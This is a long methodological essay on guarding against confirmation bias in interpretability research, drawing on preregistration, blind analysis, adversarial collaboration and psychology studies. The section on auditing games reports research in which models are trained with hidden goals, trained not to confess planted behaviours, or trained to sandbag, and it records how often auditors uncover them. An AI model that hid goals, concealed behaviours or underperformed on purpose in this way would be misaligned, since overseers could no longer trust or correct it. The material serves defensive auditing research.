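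The comparison with physics works only if the explanations make the same predictions on every input. Two accounts of a circuit may match on every input a researcher has tried and differ on the next one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives this as a reason why explanations so often fail in new settings. Choosing the simplest account doesn't solve this. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more component. They suggest stricter requirements instead, such as accounting for every component the explanation leaves out.

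Another reply is that an explanation can be partly wrong and still be useful. An account that recovers 72% of the parentheses network's performance might help a researcher find unbalanced strings the network wrongly accepts. The member of the Redwood team who was confused by the scores thought it plausible both that such explanations were good enough for safety work and that they were too incomplete to be of any use. They proposed testing this by giving people a practical task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network, and checking whether the explanation helps.

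Neither reply helps someone who has to explain why a model made a particular decision. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine article "el", and a neuron that causes this choice. In the examples available, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could represent either property. Both explanations make the same predictions about when the neuron is active and how switching it off affects the article. But the neuron is evidence of bias only if it responds to doctors, because the model is then inferring gender from a profession. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher needs a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor.

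## Fixing predictions in advance and letting others test

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron like the one in Lee and colleagues' translation example and tests it on a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor. Its activation is about half the usual value. If she hopes the neuron responds to doctors, she can call this low, and if she hopes it responds to men, she can call it high. The result can count against her explanation only if she decided beforehand which activations count as high.

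She can do this by preregistering the test. The table shows a short record for an invented study of this neuron.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Neuron 812 in layer 9 |
| Favoured hypothesis | It responds to doctors |
| Rival hypothesis | It responds to men |
| Results so far | It fires on 48 of 50 sentences about male doctors and 2 of 50 about women in other jobs |
| New data | 100 sentences about female doctors and 100 about men in other jobs, written by a colleague |
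| Measure | Share of each group with an activation above 1.0 |
| The favourite passes if | It fires on at least 80% of the female doctors and at most 20% of the other men |
| The rival passes if | It fires on at most 20% of the female doctors and at least 80% of the other men |
| Any other result | Neither explanation passes |
| Null control | The same test on 100 random neurons from layer 9 |
| Changes | One run, with every later change reported and explained |

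The row for other results is easy to leave out. Without it, a researcher who finds that the neuron fires on 60% of the female doctors and 45% of the other men could write that it "mainly" responds to doctors. The record also includes the layer and the threshold, so she can't try several of each and report only the combination that gives the best result.

Recording a prediction in advance doesn't fix a badly designed test. For example, if researchers compare a neuron's responses to two groups of sentences and a pronoun appears in only one group, the neuron could pass the test by responding to the pronoun rather than to the predicted feature.

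An interpretability researcher also can't easily prove that she made her prediction before seeing the results. In a clinical trial, the patients' outcomes don't exist yet when the doctors register their plan. But a researcher with an open model can run 200 sentences in seconds, look at the results and then publish them as a prediction. The date on the record shows only when she announced it. She can make the prediction more credible by having a colleague withhold the new test sentences until the record is public, or by promising to run the test on a model that nobody has released yet.

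### Four pass marks for a small network

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, says he set numerical pass marks before the analysis. He trained a network with 104,448 parameters to read sequences of three kinds of bracket. At each position, it had to output the current symbol, the number of brackets still open and whether the sequence was valid so far. He then wrote a full account of how the network did this and tested it in four ways. He also tested whether the account applied to four more networks, which had the same input and output weights but had learned their other weights separately.

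| What the test compares | Pass mark | First network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Difference below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three pass, one fails |
| Weights | Difference below 0.001 | 0 | All fail (0.26 to 0.30) |
| Predicted and measured effects of replacing a component | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 | All fail (0.52 to 0.69) |
| Predicted and measured damage from removing a component | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 | The same measurement as the row above |

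The first network failed the first of four tests and passed the other three, but McCann calls those three passes trivial. His account consisted of the network's own weights with a role attached to each part, so the second test compared the network with itself. In the last two tests, his method of prediction gives the measured effect by mathematical necessity, apart from small rounding errors. The first test was the only one the network could have failed, but it compares the network's outputs with the right answers, so it measures how well the network does the task more than how it does it.

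McCann did not relax the pass mark after the result narrowly missed it. To check that the test could detect a serious fault, he also damaged a copy of the network so that it confused neighbouring bracket counts. The copy scored 977 times worse.

The failures on the other networks led to his main finding. He proposed that separately trained networks store much the same information along different directions, as if the whole space had been rotated. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network rebuilt another's activations worse than a constant guess would. After he fitted a single rotation between the two networks, the autoencoder did almost as well as on its own network. He found a similar pattern in nine versions of Pythia with about 70 million parameters each. The four pass marks didn't test this idea, because he thought of it after seeing the failures. The Pythia results are better evidence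 for it than the bracket-network results that suggested it, but both kinds of network are tiny compared with current language models.

Readers can check only part of the preregistration. The paper cites an earlier "position piece" for its plan, not a dated entry in a public registry. It calls a change to the training method the project's one deviation from that plan, but reports at least three others. McCann used 10 million samples instead of 100 million, replaced a planned hand-written program with the annotated weights, and changed how he predicted the effects of components.

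The last change matters most because the planned method's predictions had correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 with the measured effects, far below the pass mark of 0.99, while the new method could hardly fail on the first network. McCann explains this and tells readers not to treat those passes as evidence for his account. A reader who saw only "pre-registered" and three passes out of four would have been badly misled.

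### What happened in psychology and medicine

Medicine has required registration for longer than most fields. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun to register their main outcomes in advance. We would expect this drop if researchers had previously chosen whichever outcome looked best. But ordinary care for heart disease also improved over those decades, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and comparing the two periods can't separate these explanations.

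Psychologists have gone further with registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 of these with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 52-point gap has several possible causes. A registered report limits the researchers' freedom to choose an analysis and stops the journal from rejecting a dull result. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, often because someone doubted them, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they think are likely to fail. Nobody assigned studies to the two formats at random, so the gap doesn't measure how much bias the format removes.

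Researchers who register a plan often depart from it. Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* and found only two that followed their plans completely. One other study disclosed all its deviations, and nine disclosed none. In medicine, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared the reported outcomes of 67 trials in leading journals with the registered outcomes and found misreporting in 58.

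Deviating from the plan can be sensible, for example if a researcher finds that her planned measure doesn't work. Readers still need to know about the change, because it gives her another chance to choose what suits her explanation. Preregistration therefore helps most when someone compares the paper with the plan, and these audits suggest that journals often didn't make that comparison.

### Hiding the answer from the analyst

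A researcher who preregisters a study has to foresee every decision. With blind analysis, she can make some decisions after seeing the data, but without knowing which ones would favour her hypothesis. Someone alters the data so that the researchers don't know their results until they have mostly finished the analysis (Stanford News, 2015). Physicists have done this for decades, for example by adding a secret constant to a measurement.

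*Blind Analyses*, a set of physics slides, describes a search for particles with a third of an electron's charge. The experimenters levitated tiny metal spheres in a magnetic field, measured their charges and in 1981 published results that seemed to show such fractions. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested repeating the work with an unknown random number added to each charge. When the experimenters analysed new data this way and subtracted the numbers only at the end, the fractional charges disappeared. With the random numbers added, they could no longer keep or discard a measurement according to how close it came to a third. Because the data were new, this doesn't prove that bias caused the first result.

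The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter (2015) urged other sciences to adopt blinding. They listed motives that distort how scientists read data, including supporting one's own theory, refuting competitors and avoiding "odd" results (quoted in Inside Higher Ed). They also argue that blinding exposes researchers to unexpected patterns, which can make them more creative as well as more critical.

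Interpretability researchers could hide several things from themselves.

| What a colleague hides | What the researcher has to decide without knowing it |
|---|---|
| A feature's proposed label | What the texts that activate the feature have in common |
| Which activations come from the trained network and which from a random one | Whether they contain the claimed structure |
| Which direction is the favourite and which has scrambled labels | Which results to exclude and how to measure the effect |

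Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators, who didn't know which sentences were random, worked in much this way. A researcher who claims that training produced a certain pattern could ask a colleague for five pairs of plots, each with one from the trained network and one from a random network. If she can't really tell them apart, her chance of picking the trained network in all five pairs is

(1/2)⁵ = 3%

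A researcher who claims to have found a pattern in a trained network can test the claim by having a colleague show her unlabeled plots from that network and a random one. She then has to use the pattern to tell them apart. The colleague should first remove other clues, such as the scale of the plot, because a trained network's activations may be larger than a random one's.

Blinding needs at least two parties. *Flexible Yet Fair*, which recommends blinding to psychologists, describes a data manager who hides the outcome and an analyst who chooses the analysis. Blinding can't correct a method that is flawed regardless of what the researcher hopes to find. For example, someone who reads only the 20 texts that most activate a neuron will miss the same errors whether or not she knows the neuron's label.

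### Auditing games

Researchers can also run an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden property. Another team, who don't know what the property is, investigates the model and reports a conclusion. The first team can then check that conclusion against a known answer, which most interpretability research lacks.

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even where those scores were wrong. Three of four teams discovered the goal. All three could examine the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. This suggests that fuller access helped, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

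People can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore gave the same game to an AI agent. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both important to the agent's successes. The single agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, but separate investigators can reduce this problem if they start with different ideas. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate on a new one might be lower.

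Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They taught some models the behaviour with example conversations and others with documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

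The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, and it raised the rate to 58.0%. It didn't look inside the network. The next table shows the average change when the agent received one of five interpretability tools.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Change from adding an interpretability tool |
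|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

A tool could help a lot in one case and still help little on average. On one of the easier models, whose answers were sceptical of laws about AI, the agent succeeded once in 16 runs without extra tools and eight times with sparse autoencoders. It succeeded 15 times with each of two tools that didn't use the model's internals.

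Tools could also mislead the agent. Shifting a model's activations towards "honesty" made the model admit to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. The agent succeeded in only 22.3% of runs with this tool. In other runs, it could read summaries of conversations from a separate auditing program. When it did, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. It sometimes missed behaviours it would normally have found. An AI auditor can therefore become stuck on the first promising idea, as people do.

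Every model in *AuditBench* has something to find, so the success rate doesn't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models among five. A person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither harmless model, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. The game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) was much harder. The investigators correctly classified one model in five at first, and two in five after they received more powerful methods. Some other methods looked promising once the investigators knew the answers, but Taylor and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that the team could have won.

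### Whether planted properties resemble natural ones

A tool that finds planted behaviours is useful for safety only if it also finds behaviours that arise by accident. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, and this may leave unusually clear traces.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method used to train a quirk into a model affects how easily it can be detected. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks from the models' activations on text mostly unrelated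 to the quirks.

How easily the tools detected a quirk depended strongly on how the model had learned it. A quirk was often harder to detect when the researchers mixed examples of the quirk into the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards, and generally harder still when the model had learned it by imitating another model. A tool could therefore look excellent in one auditing game and poor in another with the same hidden behaviour.

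*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes criteria for making planted behaviours more realistic and finds that they correlate with how easy the models are to audit. It warns that researchers could satisfy the criteria without making the models more realistic. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is still unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones. A win in an auditing game is good evidence that an investigator can find that kind of planted property without knowing the answer, but much weaker evidence about a property that nobody planted.

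### Designing a test with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people who support rival theories design an experiment together and agree in advance what each theory predicts. Each side has a reason to notice if the other's predictions are too vague to be proved wrong. *How scientists fool themselves*, a 2015 feature in *Nature*, mentions working with academic rivals as one way to reduce bias.

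The best-known recent example is a test of two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the front of the brain plays a central part in this. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a certain kind of interconnected structure, which the theory's supporters expect to find mainly at the back of the brain. The Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of both theories and researchers committed to neither, published the test in *Nature* in 2025. The consortium showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, while recording their brain activity with three methods.

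| | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| A main prediction | A burst of activity at the front when a picture appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the picture is visible, with areas there staying synchronised |
| Result | A burst when it appeared, but generally none when it disappeared | Lasting activity, but not the lasting synchronisation |

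Each theory got some predictions right and failed others that its supporters had agreed to. Neither side gave up its theory.

In 2023, before the paper appeared, press reports of the first results suggested that integrated information theory was ahead. 124 researchers then signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience, a label other scientists thought unfair. One objection in the letter was that the experiments had tested predictions with no logical connection to the theory's core. If this objection is right, neither a success nor a failure on those predictions is much evidence for or against the theory itself. This is Duhem's problem again, and signing a list of predictions doesn't solve it. The two sides would also have to agree beforehand which failures would count against the core of each theory and which only against a detail.

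Fixing predictions in advance and letting others test them should be easier with a small network than with a brain. In the dispute over how networks compose permutations, an opponent who favoured the matrix explanation could have asked Stander and colleagues to test their own explanation on addition modulo a prime before they published, instead of leaving that test to Wu and colleagues.

### Leaving room to explore

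Researchers can only preregister tests of ideas they have already had. Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that interpretability is too young to behave like a mature science. Physicists can test one theory of gravity against another because they have good reason to think that one of the theories they are considering is true. A physicist in the 1800s who compared explanations of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear fusion, however carefully she designed the test. Interpretability researchers still disagree about basic matters, such as whether it makes sense to divide a network into features.

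Olah and Jermyn also distrust precise measurements of the wrong thing. Researchers can define a score, measure it many times and add error bars without showing that it tracks the property named in their paper's title. In Olah and Jermyn's own work, a change to the training of sparse autoencoders looked promising in the summary numbers, but when they read through the features, they found that the numbers were misleading. If they had chosen that score in advance, their mistake would have looked more rigorous.

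They suggest looking for a "signal of structure", which they define as a pattern that can't have come from the measurement or any other outside source, and so must reflect something in the object itself. Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells. The cells were too detailed to be noise or a flaw in the microscope, so the drawings would have been good evidence even if he had looked at hundreds of dull objects first and reported only this one. They see a similar pattern in the weights between curve-detecting neurons in an image network.

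This is a good answer to the charge that all qualitative evidence is cherry-picked, because a pattern can be so unlikely to arise by chance that even a long search wouldn't produce it. But such a pattern rules out only noise and artefacts, and Olah and Jermyn accept that people could still argue about what the curve neurons' weights mean. Marks and Tegmark's plots of true and false statements also had obvious structure, but it could have come from either truth or plausibility.

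Ruling out other sources of a pattern is also hard. Olah and Jermyn give saliency maps as an example and write that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

Nanda's advice to new researchers suggests how to combine exploration with preregistration. He divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, understanding it and writing it up. While exploring, a researcher tries to learn as much as she can about the system and may not have a hypothesis. She starts testing particular hypotheses in the understanding stage. A preregistration record belongs between these two stages, since before then she would have little to put in it.

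The researcher with the doctor neuron could spend a month reading whatever activates it, changing her mind every day, without setting any pass marks. She would then write her record and ask her colleague for the 200 new sentences, which would serve the same purpose as Eftekharizadeh's final set of questions. If neither explanation passes, she can use those sentences to look for a better one, perhaps that the neuron responds to people in authority, but she will need new sentences to test it.

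## Whether considering alternatives reduces the bias

A record like the one for the doctor neuron includes a rival hypothesis, which improves the test by predicting a different result. Chamberlin and Platt thought that a scientist who keeps several explanations in mind would also judge each of them more fairly. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) place Platt's method in a tradition, going back to Francis Bacon, of advising people to consider the opposite. Psychologists have tested this advice for decades, mostly on students, and computer scientists have recently tried it on language models.

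### Imagining the opposite result

Two of the psychologists who ran the 1979 capital punishment experiment later looked for a way to reduce the bias they had found. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments with 150 people in total. In the first, they again gave students studies for and against the death penalty. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. Asking this question reduced the bias more than trying to be objective did. Considering the opposite also worked better in the second experiment, in which students chose questions to test an impression of someone's personality.

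A researcher can ask herself the same question when an ablation supports her explanation, before she decides whether to check it for bugs.

Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether an alternative has to be the opposite of the original hypothesis to reduce the bias. They gave 307 students information about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, including four answers each had given on a test of risk-taking. Two of each firefighter's answers were risky and two were cautious, so the data contained no relationship between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained in writing why a particular relationship might exist, some explained two different relationships, and a control group did arithmetic. All of them then estimated the real relationship.

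| What the students explained | Average rating (1 = strongly negative, 7 = none, 13 = strongly positive) | Average estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.24 | 0.32 |
| Why risk-takers might do better | 10.12 | 0.65 |
| Why risk-takers might do worse | 5.87 | −0.17 |
| Why risk-taking might not matter | 8.10 | 0.29 |
| Any two of these | 8.24 to 8.93 | 0.26 to 0.33 |

Explaining an imaginary relationship was enough to make students believe in it. Explaining a second one removed this effect, whichever two relationships they explained.

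Hirt and Markman also tested rival accounts of why this worked. If students had averaged their two explanations, those who explained "worse" and "doesn't matter" should have given lower ratings than those who explained "better" and "doesn't matter", but the ratings didn't differ. If a second explanation had only confused them, they should have chosen the middle of the scale and reported less confidence, but they did neither. When they justified their estimates, they were as likely to mention a relationship they hadn't explained as one they had. The second explanation seems to have prompted them to consider alternatives in general.

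Giving a second explanation only brought students' estimates back to those of the control group, who had explained nothing. They still estimated a correlation of about 0.3 after reading data that contained none, although they may have drawn on other beliefs about firefighters. In a third study, the effect depended on how plausible students found the alternative. A weak rival hypothesis may therefore do little to reduce a researcher's own bias, and may also provide a poor test.

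### Looking for two rules at once

In *Strategies of Rule Discovery in an Inference Task* (1980), Tweney and colleagues changed Wason's number task so that students had to discover two rules. The experimenter called any three increasing numbers, such as 2 4 6, "DAX" and every other set of three "MED". About 60% of students got the DAX rule right at their first announcement, compared with about 20% in the usual version. Gale and Ball (2006) describe a similar difference in their study of why the two-rule version is easier.

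One explanation is that the new task let students keep their habit of making positive tests. A student who thinks that MED means "decreasing numbers" will probably try 6 4 2 as a positive test of that idea. The same numbers are a negative test of her idea about DAX, which is the kind of test Wason's students needed. Tweney and colleagues had also tried telling students to look for disconfirming cases. Those students changed which numbers they tried but didn't discover the rule more often.

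The second rule in this experiment is an unusual rival, because it covers exactly the cases that the first leaves out. This helps when a person's first guess is too narrow and the exceptions are easy to find. Exceptions would be harder to find for the researcher with the date neuron. Suppose she describes both the texts that make it fire and the texts that don't, and tests the second description on random texts without dates. In her corpus, 900 of the 99,800 texts without dates make the neuron fire, so she would need to read about 110 such random texts, on average, to find one exception.

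### Detectives and intelligence analysts

In experiments by Barbara O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth, people read a police file about a murder. Nearly everyone named the obvious suspect when asked halfway through, according to *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a blog post about the work. They still tended to suspect that person after reading the second half, which pointed more strongly to someone else. Giving reasons why their suspect might be innocent reduced this bias.

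O'Brien's 2009 study compared that exercise with listing more suspects. People who argued against their own suspect were again less biased, but people who named additional suspects weren't. Hirt and Markman's students had benefited from any plausible alternative, but they had to explain why it might be true. An investigator can add two names to a list without thinking about what is wrong with her case against the first suspect. Similarly, a researcher could write "or it may respond to plausibility" without asking which of her results plausibility would explain.

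The Innocence Project (2017), which works to free wrongly convicted people, lists counter-arguments and official devil's advocates among possible remedies for confirmation bias in police work. Its preliminary review found that most studies demonstrate the bias, but few measure whether a remedy reduces it.

Intelligence agencies have a more elaborate procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. She favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. A table for the falsehood direction would show which results fit both falsehood and negation words, and which fit only one.

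Trials of the method have been disappointing. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem where the right probabilities could be calculated. The analysts taught the method didn't follow all of its steps. Evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that analysts trained in the method were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly worse at estimating probabilities. Martha Whitesmith (2019) tested a version taught to British analysts and found no significant reduction in confirmation bias.

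Fifty analysts are too few to rule out a modest benefit. But the method has a weakness that more training wouldn't fix, because marking evidence "consistent" with a hypothesis doesn't record how strongly the hypothesis predicts it. If a result has a probability of 0.9 under the falsehood hypothesis and 0.5 under a rival, an analyst might mark it consistent with both and ignore it. Its likelihood ratio is 1.8, and five independent results like it would multiply the odds of the falsehood hypothesis over the rival by about 19.

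Training that includes practice and feedback has produced more encouraging results. Sellier et al. (2019) used games that warn players about bias, show them which way it pushes their judgement, and give them personal feedback over many problems. Graduate students who had played before working on a business case made better decisions than students who hadn't yet played, even though nobody had told them the case tested for bias. Their written answers suggest they improved because they relied less on confirmatory tests. The course timetable determined who trained first, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

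Asking for too many alternatives can make the bias worse. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002, *When Debiasing Backfires*) told people how a historical war had ended and asked them to list ways it could have ended differently. People asked for ten ways thought the real outcome had been more inevitable than people asked for two. Listing ten is hard, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few alternatives existed. In other experiments, people were given a report and then learned that it was false. Those who had listed many reasons for a different outcome continued to believe the report more than those who had listed few.

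A researcher who spends five minutes listing ways her hypothesis could be false, as Nanda suggests, may have the same experience. If she soon runs out of ideas, she could conclude that her hypothesis is safe when she has only learned that thinking of rival hypotheses is hard.

### Showing several explanations side by side

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran an early test with explanations of neural networks. They recruited 950 people online for 19 studies of four methods for explaining how a network classified a photograph. Two methods highlight parts of the photograph, and the other two match its parts to pieces of earlier photographs. Most of the studies used photographs of birds, whose species few participants could recognise for themselves.

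In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species, without the names, and chose the right one. The table gives the results for birds.

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right species chosen from four, when the network was right |
|---|---|---|---|
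| GradCAM | 72% | 67% | 71% |
| BagNet | 76% | 58% | 46% |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% | 55% |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% | 34% |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants believed wrong predictions more than half the time. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but the participants had no explanation of their own to defend, and a general tendency to say yes would produce the same result.

Choosing one of four options removes that tendency, because nobody can say yes to all of them. But when the network was wrong, people still chose the right species only 26% of the time with GradCAM and 32% with BagNet, where guessing would give 25%. They could compare the explanations, but these apparently contained little that helped. The study also doesn't show how much the comparison reduced bias, since the two tasks asked different questions and guessing would give a different score on each. The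 image classifiers it used are now old, and most participants had little experience of machine learning.

### Language models in number games

Language models now write and test explanations of other networks, so researchers also need to know how these models choose tests. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models a version of Wason's task with 16 hidden rules. A model guessed the rule, proposed three numbers, learned whether they fitted the rule, and repeated this up to 45 times. The team also calculated Wason's ratio of incompatible to compatible tests, which rises as a model makes more negative tests.

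They tested eight models, three of them both with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its thoughts before answering. This gave eleven settings, each with 80 games. They also tried two prompts based on remedies for the bias in people. In the "think in opposites" prompt, they told the model to choose a property of its last three numbers and reverse it. The other prompt used the two-rule game with DAX and MED. The table averages the results across models.

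| | Usual prompt | Think in opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six settings with reasoning** | | | |
| Rule discovered | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Incompatible-to-compatible ratio | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| **Five settings without reasoning** | | | |
| Rule discovered | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Incompatible-to-compatible ratio | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Jhaveri and colleagues summarise the benefit as a rise in discovery from 42% to 56%, which matches the settings with reasoning. Across all eleven settings, the average rises from about 32% to 39%. The two-rule prompt lowered discovery in some cases. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B found 33% of the rules with the usual prompt but only 10% when it had to look for two rules.

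Longer reasoning could explain some of the gains, since several models wrote much more after receiving the new prompts, but it doesn't explain all of them. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 34% to 58% with the two-rule prompt, although it wrote only about 1% more per turn. QwQ-32B improved from 50% to 59% when it had to think in opposites, even though it wrote less.

Reasoning mode did not help by reducing confirmation bias either. Turning it on raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41% but lowered its ratio from 0.50 to 0.14, and the two smaller Qwen3 models changed in the same way. All three discovered more rules even though a larger share of their tests fitted their current guess, perhaps because they learned more from each answer or thought of better rules. The number of negative tests an agent makes is therefore not a measure of how well it reasons.

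The team also trained models on their own transcripts from the "think in opposites" games, then gave them hard mathematics problems and up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. The smallest model eventually solved 60% of one set of problems, compared with 33% before training. A larger model's gains were so small that they could be due to chance. However, the models always learned when an answer was wrong, and interpretability researchers seldom get such feedback.

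Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, object that the number game didn't track how each guess was related to the hidden rule. Klayman and Ha had shown that this relationship determines which tests can refute a guess. Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with categories of things. For example, a model might see a bat, a bird and a tarsier when the rule was "animals". If it guessed "vertebrates", the answer for every vertebrate it tested would be yes, and it could discover its mistake only by testing something that wasn't a vertebrate, such as an insect. They chose the opening examples to encourage guesses that were too narrow.

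Each of 12 models played 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, identifying 75% of the categories, and only 27% of its tests were positive. Models without reasoning identified at most 41%, and between 66% and 82% of their tests were positive. Reasoning didn't always help, since GPT-5-Nano has it but identified only 12%.

Across all 1,200 games, the estimated odds of success were about 60 times higher in a game with only negative tests than in one with only positive tests. Much of this difference comes from the design of the games, which made positive tests nearly useless. The result shows that many models did not identify which kind of test they needed. It doesn't show that they should prefer negative tests elsewhere, and Bertolazzi and colleagues say they don't assume this.

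### Agents that test their own explanations

Two studies from 2026 examined agents doing real interpretability work. An agent here is a language model that can run experiments and decide what to do next. Both teams gave agents a circuit that other researchers had located and asked them what each component did.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that nearly follows Platt's method. In every round it reviewed its latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and chose the next experiments. It averaged 14.2 research tool calls per component. On six circuits from published papers, the agent agreed with the human explanations about as often as a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote an explanation in one pass.

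This could mean that rival hypotheses didn't help, but the model's knowledge of published results complicates the comparison. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind both systems, could recite the components of the indirect-object circuit and their published functions without running any experiments. An agent that remembers the answer starts with a favoured hypothesis, and it scores well by keeping that hypothesis when the test is based on published answers. Both systems got much worse when the team scrambled most of the experimental results, so they weren't relying only on memory.

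The published explanations may also be wrong. One paper described a component of a small Pythia model as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

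In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using 84 small networks built to follow known programs. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, then plans and runs an experiment. If the experiment refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, for up to three attempts in total. For 17 components, two people scored whether the planned experiment could support or refute the hypothesis, from 0 for no real test to 2 for a full one, and the team kept the lower score. The table compares four models running HyVE. Apart from these experiment scores, its figures cover all 84 networks.

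| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the planned test (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.41 | 1.24 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 80% | 93% | 62% |
| Networks whose task it described correctly | 63% | 83% | 75% | 25% |
| The same, without testing hypotheses | 60% | 69% | 65% | 24% |

GPT-5.4 planned the best tests but often couldn't run them. Qwen3-Coder sometimes planned experiments that tested only part of its claim. For example, one hypothesis was that a component detected spam by combining information from earlier words, but the plan didn't test whether the component used earlier words.

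Removing the testing stage lowered the share of correct descriptions by between 1 and 14 percentage points. Agents could still often get the right answer without testing, because the networks did simple tasks such as counting and sorting. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It described as many tasks correctly as HyVE did with the same model. But it changed the network's activations in only 15 cases, relied on observation in 12, and in the other four guessed from the examples without loading the network. Someone who checked only its final answers wouldn't know that it had skipped the causal test in about half of the cases.

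Skipping or misreading that test matters more in a naturally trained model. On a ten-component circuit for addition in Llama-3-8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 explained six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had described the most toy networks correctly, got one right and seven wrong. It often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

HyVE can reject its own hypothesis, but it considers only one at a time. A planned experiment can get a perfect score even if a rival hypothesis would predict the same result. Haklay and colleagues' agent considered several hypotheses, but they compared it with a system that couldn't run new experiments. Neither study compared the same agent with and without rival hypotheses, so we don't know how much the rivals contributed.

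### From students to researchers

Number games are useful because the experimenter knows the answer and can count every test, but they leave out much of what makes interpretability hard. A student who guesses "increasing by two" knows that some simple rule exists and can try another a minute later. An interpretability researcher may have spent months on her explanation, the component she is studying may have no simple function, and her experiments give noisy results.

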